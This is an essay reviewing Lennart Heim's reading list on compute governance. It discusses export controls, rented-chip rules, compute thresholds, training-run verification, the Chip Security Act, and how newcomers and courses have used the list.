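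A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. Tim Fist, Heim and Jordan Schneider wrote about evasion of the controls in a 2023 article on the list, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now covers rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and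 Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is enough for many commercial uses but far below the tens of thousands of chips in a leading training cluster.

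### Compute funds and customer checks

The list also includes proposals to give people more compute. In a 2021 white paper, researchers at Stanford proposed a national resource for American academics, who could no longer afford to train leading models. Markus Anderljung, Heim and Toby Shevlane suggested in 2022 that a fund should also give academics controlled access to finished models. Much safety research needs a capable model to study, and training a new one for each project would waste money.

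Governments have taken up the idea of public compute on a small scale. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, became fully operational in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. xAI's Colossus had nearly 40 times as many. Public funds have not reversed the shift toward private compute, as companies' share of the performance in the supercomputer dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public funds can still pay for work that needs hundreds of chips, including much of the research on existing models.

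Allocation also means keeping compute from people who should not have it, and cloud companies could help with this. Janet Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that these companies follow "know your customer" rules, as banks do, for clients who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. The provider would check who the client is and report very large uses to the government. Providers already have much of the information they would need. Heim and colleagues point out that they know how many chips a customer uses, which type and when. They can often tell training from inference, because a system that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while a training run usually reads data stored nearby.

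President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for such reporting on foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea by requiring data centres to find out where their customers and those customers' parent companies are headquartered. This test is cruder than Egan and Heim's, because the result depends on whether a developer is based in, say, California or Beijing, and not on how careful it is.

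### Compute thresholds

Biden's order also introduced the first prominent compute threshold. Developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and share the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and perhaps a month in practice. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

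Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but other laws use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is aimed at models trained on the same scale.

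Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best case against relying on compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and methods let small models outperform much larger ones, and techniques applied after training add capabilities that aren't reflected in the amount of training compute. A fixed threshold will therefore become outdated, and she thought the existing ones were likely to fail. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

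DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The original GPT-4 is a weaker model but is above the EU's threshold.

Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They published the first version two months before Hooker's paper, so it is only partly a reply, but it addresses her main point. They think a threshold should serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and should not by itself determine what a developer must do. Compute suits that purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it costs little to measure. Capability tests are more informative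 about risk, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. It is a weaker answer for the models that a filter lets through, because nobody takes a second look at those. The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model is not so risky. Thresholds seem worth keeping as long as someone has the power to revise them and to examine models that fall below them. Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, also said that the numbers would need regular revision.

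### Checking training runs and chips

A threshold relies on developers to report their compute honestly. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check these reports, which Heim calls "one of the most thorough proposals of a compute monitoring regime". Each chip would occasionally store in its memory a hash of the model weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep records of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run produced each hash. The inspectors could then repeat short stretches of that run to confirm that the records were genuine.

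Random sampling is what makes this affordable. If a developer used a fraction *p* of its chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors checked *s* chips whose logs would reveal it, they would find at least one guilty chip with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were used to break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The scheme also depends on knowing where the chips are, since a developer with enough unregistered chips could avoid it. It remains a research proposal, and changes in how companies train models have made it harder to apply. In reinforcement learning, many chips only generate attempts, and the model weights on those chips stay the same for long periods, so snapshots of them show little about what the model is learning.

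Shavit's log is one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism. The list added two reports on these mechanisms in 2024, from the think tanks CNAS and RAND. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that slows down or stops unless a regulator periodically renews its digital licence. They also discuss chips that can communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, so that nobody can join thousands of them into a training cluster. The H800 was a mild version of this idea, but V3 showed that moderately slower connections do not prevent serious training, so a useful limit would have to be much stricter. Chip owners can attack all such mechanisms because they physically possess the chips. A remote off-switch would also be dangerous if the wrong person gained control of it.

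The proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, does less. It was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and is meant to show whether exported chips have been smuggled. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among several options, including inspections and "ping" location checks. A ping check measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. No signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

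The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

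Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's deadlines are too long and that it allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving smuggled chips away. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about inspections is sound, and surprise visits would be an easy improvement. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text due in December. Even if the bill passes, a chip in Malaysia can report its location accurately while it trains a model for a company in Beijing, so the government will still need to know who is renting it.

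## How the list was shared, updated and used by newcomers

The earliest known public link to *Transformative AI and Compute* is under "Lennart's work" on the page for Heim's interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, which Wiblin and Harris published on 22 June 2023. The link was probably there from the start, because the same set of links still describes Heim's work on compute efficiency as a draft report, and the finished paper came out that November. The list itself is probably older, and Heim seems to have written at least two of its notes in 2022. One describes the British government as calling for proposals on a national compute strategy, which it did that year. The other describes a 2022 report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as "not declassified yet".

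Berg's post followed in September, with little more than a link to *Transformative AI and Compute* and the five headings copied from its opening page. It got 24 points, well below the score for the summary of the sequence, and no comments. The lack of comments doesn't show that nobody read the document, since a bare link gives people little to argue about.

Heim kept working on the list after that. Its header says it was last updated in November 2023, with "minor updates in 2024", and a copy stored in November 2025 has the same header. The entries roughly agree with those dates. Biden's executive order and the second round of US export rules are from October 2023, and a paper by Davidson and others on cheap ways to improve models after training is from December. The 2024 updates were larger than "minor" suggests, since they added the reports on hardware-enabled mechanisms and the paper by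 Sastry and colleagues, dated 13 February 2024. There is no sign of a later edition or a successor.

### A list for browsing

Heim tells readers at the start that the list is not meant as "read all of this in this order". An overview section for beginners comes before the five parts. Its four entries cover the whole field: the paper by Sastry and colleagues, the 80,000 Hours interview, a recorded talk by Heim, and a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang that Heim calls "a bit outdated". Part 5 has 11 short subsections for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere, including books, podcasts, newsletters, YouTube channels, forecasting sites and career advice. It ends with information security, because limits on access to compute are no use if somebody can hack into the cluster.

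The notes help most when Heim gives an opinion. He thinks detailed knowledge of chip architecture is probably irrelevant to most projects, which could save a beginner several weeks. He still recommends one section of a withdrawn Chinese paper on building very large models, despite accusations of plagiarism, because he finds it a decent overview. But many entries have no note. The section on the October 2022 export controls has 12 links and no notes, so a newcomer has to work out which links are legal texts, which are commentary and which to read first.

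Parts of the list are unfinished. The section on what chip companies could do for safety contains only "[soon]". A post on joint verification experiments has the note "[requires explanation]", and the entry on computer memory has "[to explain]" followed by an ellipsis. The contents page leaves out the sections on hardware-enabled mechanisms and international governance, so several of its section numbers don't match the body. Two subsections are numbered 2.1.1.

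The list also contains small factual errors. Besides misdating the October 2022 export controls, Heim dates OpenAI's *AI and Compute* to 2020 instead of 2018 and credits CSET with a report that links to another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Anyone who follows the links will soon notice these errors. The claim in the first note of part 1 that training a large model "can cost up to $1m" is more misleading. By the last update, GPT-4 had reportedly cost about a hundred times as much.

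### Whose work is on it

The overview and the first four parts list about 140 works, not counting summaries and repeated entries. About three in ten come from four groups of publishers, judging by Heim's labels or links.

| Publisher | Works |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 13 |
| LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum | 13 |
| CSET | 10 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 6 |
| All four, with one shared post counted once | 41 |

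The overlap is larger than this, since people from these organisations also wrote papers listed under other labels. Heim is named on 13 written entries in the whole list. He also co-wrote at least three more that are listed without his name, including the paper by Sastry and colleagues, and he is the speaker or guest in several recordings. In June 2023 he was a research fellow at GovAI, an adviser to Epoch and a consultant to the OECD's AI policy group, so the list partly reflects the people he worked with.

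The list includes few critics of compute governance. Part 3 has no entry mainly about privacy, civil liberties or the case for openly published models, although Sastry and colleagues discuss some of the risks. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI hardware* warns that restricting compute could raise geopolitical tensions or concentrate power, and that bad actors could exploit monitoring schemes. The list also includes few Chinese authors. The main exceptions are the withdrawn paper and a white paper on China's computing power, included through an English-language newsletter. Most of the analysis of how export controls affect China comes from Western think tanks, banks and journalists. A separate EA Forum reading list by Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues is a good supplement on AI governance within China.

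A personal selection still has advantages over a neutral bibliography. Compute governance draws on chip engineering, trade law, economics and arms control, and few people can judge which papers in all these fields matter for AI. Heim can, and he tells readers where he disagrees with a source. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* is also a personal selection, but it is more open about this. Its compiler calls the selection opinionated, says it favours ideas he and his colleagues use regularly, and asks readers to consider how well the predictions have held up. Heim calls his entries "selected" but doesn't explain how he chose them. A sentence about his ties to GovAI and Epoch would have helped newcomers, who can't be expected to recognise the names.

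### Evidence that newcomers used it

The 80,000 Hours career guide gives the clearest endorsement, naming the list as one of its four "Top recommendations". The other three are the paper by Sastry and colleagues, Heim's interview and one of the reports on hardware-enabled mechanisms, all of which are also on the list. Heim's section on career advice links to a 2021 version of the guide. The recommendation brings the list to the right readers, but it doesn't show how many of them opened it.

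The field had very few specialists. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people focused on existential risk were forecasting AI progress through hardware, and another 10 to 20 worked on other compute governance projects. These figures are rough because the reviewer got them by asking around and counting known people. Even so, a list that helped ten people into the field would have made a noticeable difference.

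Courses share readings with the list, but this is weak evidence that the list was used, because a reader of the field would come across the shared readings without Heim's help. BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety, taught a governance course in 2023. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's copy of the syllabus, has at least five works in common with the list, including Buchanan's *The AI Triad*, Heim's talk and Shavit's paper on verification, but does not mention the list. BlueDot has also published an audio version of an article on compute trends by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues.

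The same is true of later material. *Compute governance literature review*, a final project for BlueDot's alignment course, cites several of the same works, but its text does not credit the list. *AI Governance & Liability*, one week of a student fellowship at MIT, teaches compute governance in terms of visibility, allocation and enforcement, the three uses that Sastry and colleagues describe. Their paper seems to have influenced teaching much more than the list has.

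The courses have also been updated more recently than Heim's list. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, for example, was updated in April 2025. The current version, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours over six units, each with readings, exercises and a two-hour discussion. Its public page doesn't name the readings, so it doesn't show whether Heim's list is among them. The course is better for newcomers who want deadlines and discussion, while the list suits someone with a specific question, such as how data centres work or who has proposed compute funds.

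### Who the field needs

In the interview, Heim told Wiblin that compute governance needed more technical people in think tanks, governments and AI companies. He wanted people who understood how AI chips work, ideally "in the US government right now", and people who knew how chips are made or how to train a large model. A policy has to specify numbers, such as how many chips a cluster needs, and how the chips connect, but confidentiality makes it hard to get this information from the companies. He described much of his work as translating between engineers and policymakers.

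Heim thought it was easier to learn the technical side before governance. He suggested that people already in technical jobs start reading, pick an open question, and then use a fellowship or sabbatical to test their fit. He promised to publish his own open questions within two months and asked listeners to hold him accountable. The list's section on research questions still ends with "[TODO: add updated doc]". He may have published his questions elsewhere, but a beginner following his advice would not have found them on the list.

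The 80,000 Hours guide cautions that the most needed expertise takes some years of studying or working with hardware, so reading alone won't produce the experts Heim had in mind. The list does show engineers who already have that background which policy questions their knowledge bears on. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* still describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in governance and policy work, which suggests that the shortage has lasted. In a later talk, *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim urged engineers to work on verification, which he compared to the checks behind Cold War agreements.

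Heim's career moved towards government policy. After GovAI he went to RAND, where he led the compute team at its centre on AI and security and taught at its graduate school. He has since left to work as an independent researcher in Washington, advising governments and AI companies. He is still an adjunct fellow at GovAI, and his profile page there, *Lennart Heim*, still gives his RAND titles. The list omits much of what he wrote after early 2024, including his defence of compute thresholds and a paper on the role cloud companies could play in regulation.

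### A short reading route

The best place to start is the blog post in which Heim and colleagues summarise the paper at the top of the list. People who prefer to listen can begin with the 80,000 Hours interview, which lasts well over two hours. Wiblin warns that Heim talks even faster than he does and suggests slowing the playback. Another interview, *AI compute governance with Lennart Heim*, is not on the list. It takes about 70 minutes and includes a section on which engineers the field needs.

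After that, Khan's *AI Chips* explains the hardware, and the papers by Sevilla and Pilz explain why the amount of compute matters and what happens as it gets cheaper. These explanations have aged better than their figures. The list's readings on where the world's compute is located are now too old to use alone. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* uses both supply and demand to estimate China's total at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

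The list's readings on export controls need the most updating. Reva Goujon, whose 2022 report on the controls is on the list, co-wrote Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note that compares deal-making with China, strict enforcement and a path between the two. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) looks at what the November rule on rented chips means for industry and for competition with China. Wessner (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without investment at home.

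| Order | Entry from the list | Newer companion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The summary by Heim and colleagues, then the full paper | Not needed for the main argument |
| 2 | Khan's *AI Chips* | Needed for prices only: Cottier and colleagues |
| 3 | *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* | Needed for costs: Cottier and colleagues |
| 4 | *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* | Not needed for the main argument |
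| 5 | *Compute at Scale* | Needed: *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and ChinaTalk for China |
| 6 | Egan and Heim on customer checks | Needed: Kurland |
| 7 | Goujon's 2022 report on export controls | Needed: Rhodium Group and Wessner |
| 8 | Biden's executive order, for its compute thresholds | Needed: Heim and Koessler, with Hooker's reply to the idea |
| 9 | Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | Useful for further research: the MIRI guide below |

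Readers who finish the route and want to do research can go on to *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The recommendations grew out of a fellowship in the summer of 2026 and include two reading lists, one on earlier work in technical governance and one on how to do research. MIRI published them partly because it has no plans to run another fellowship soon.
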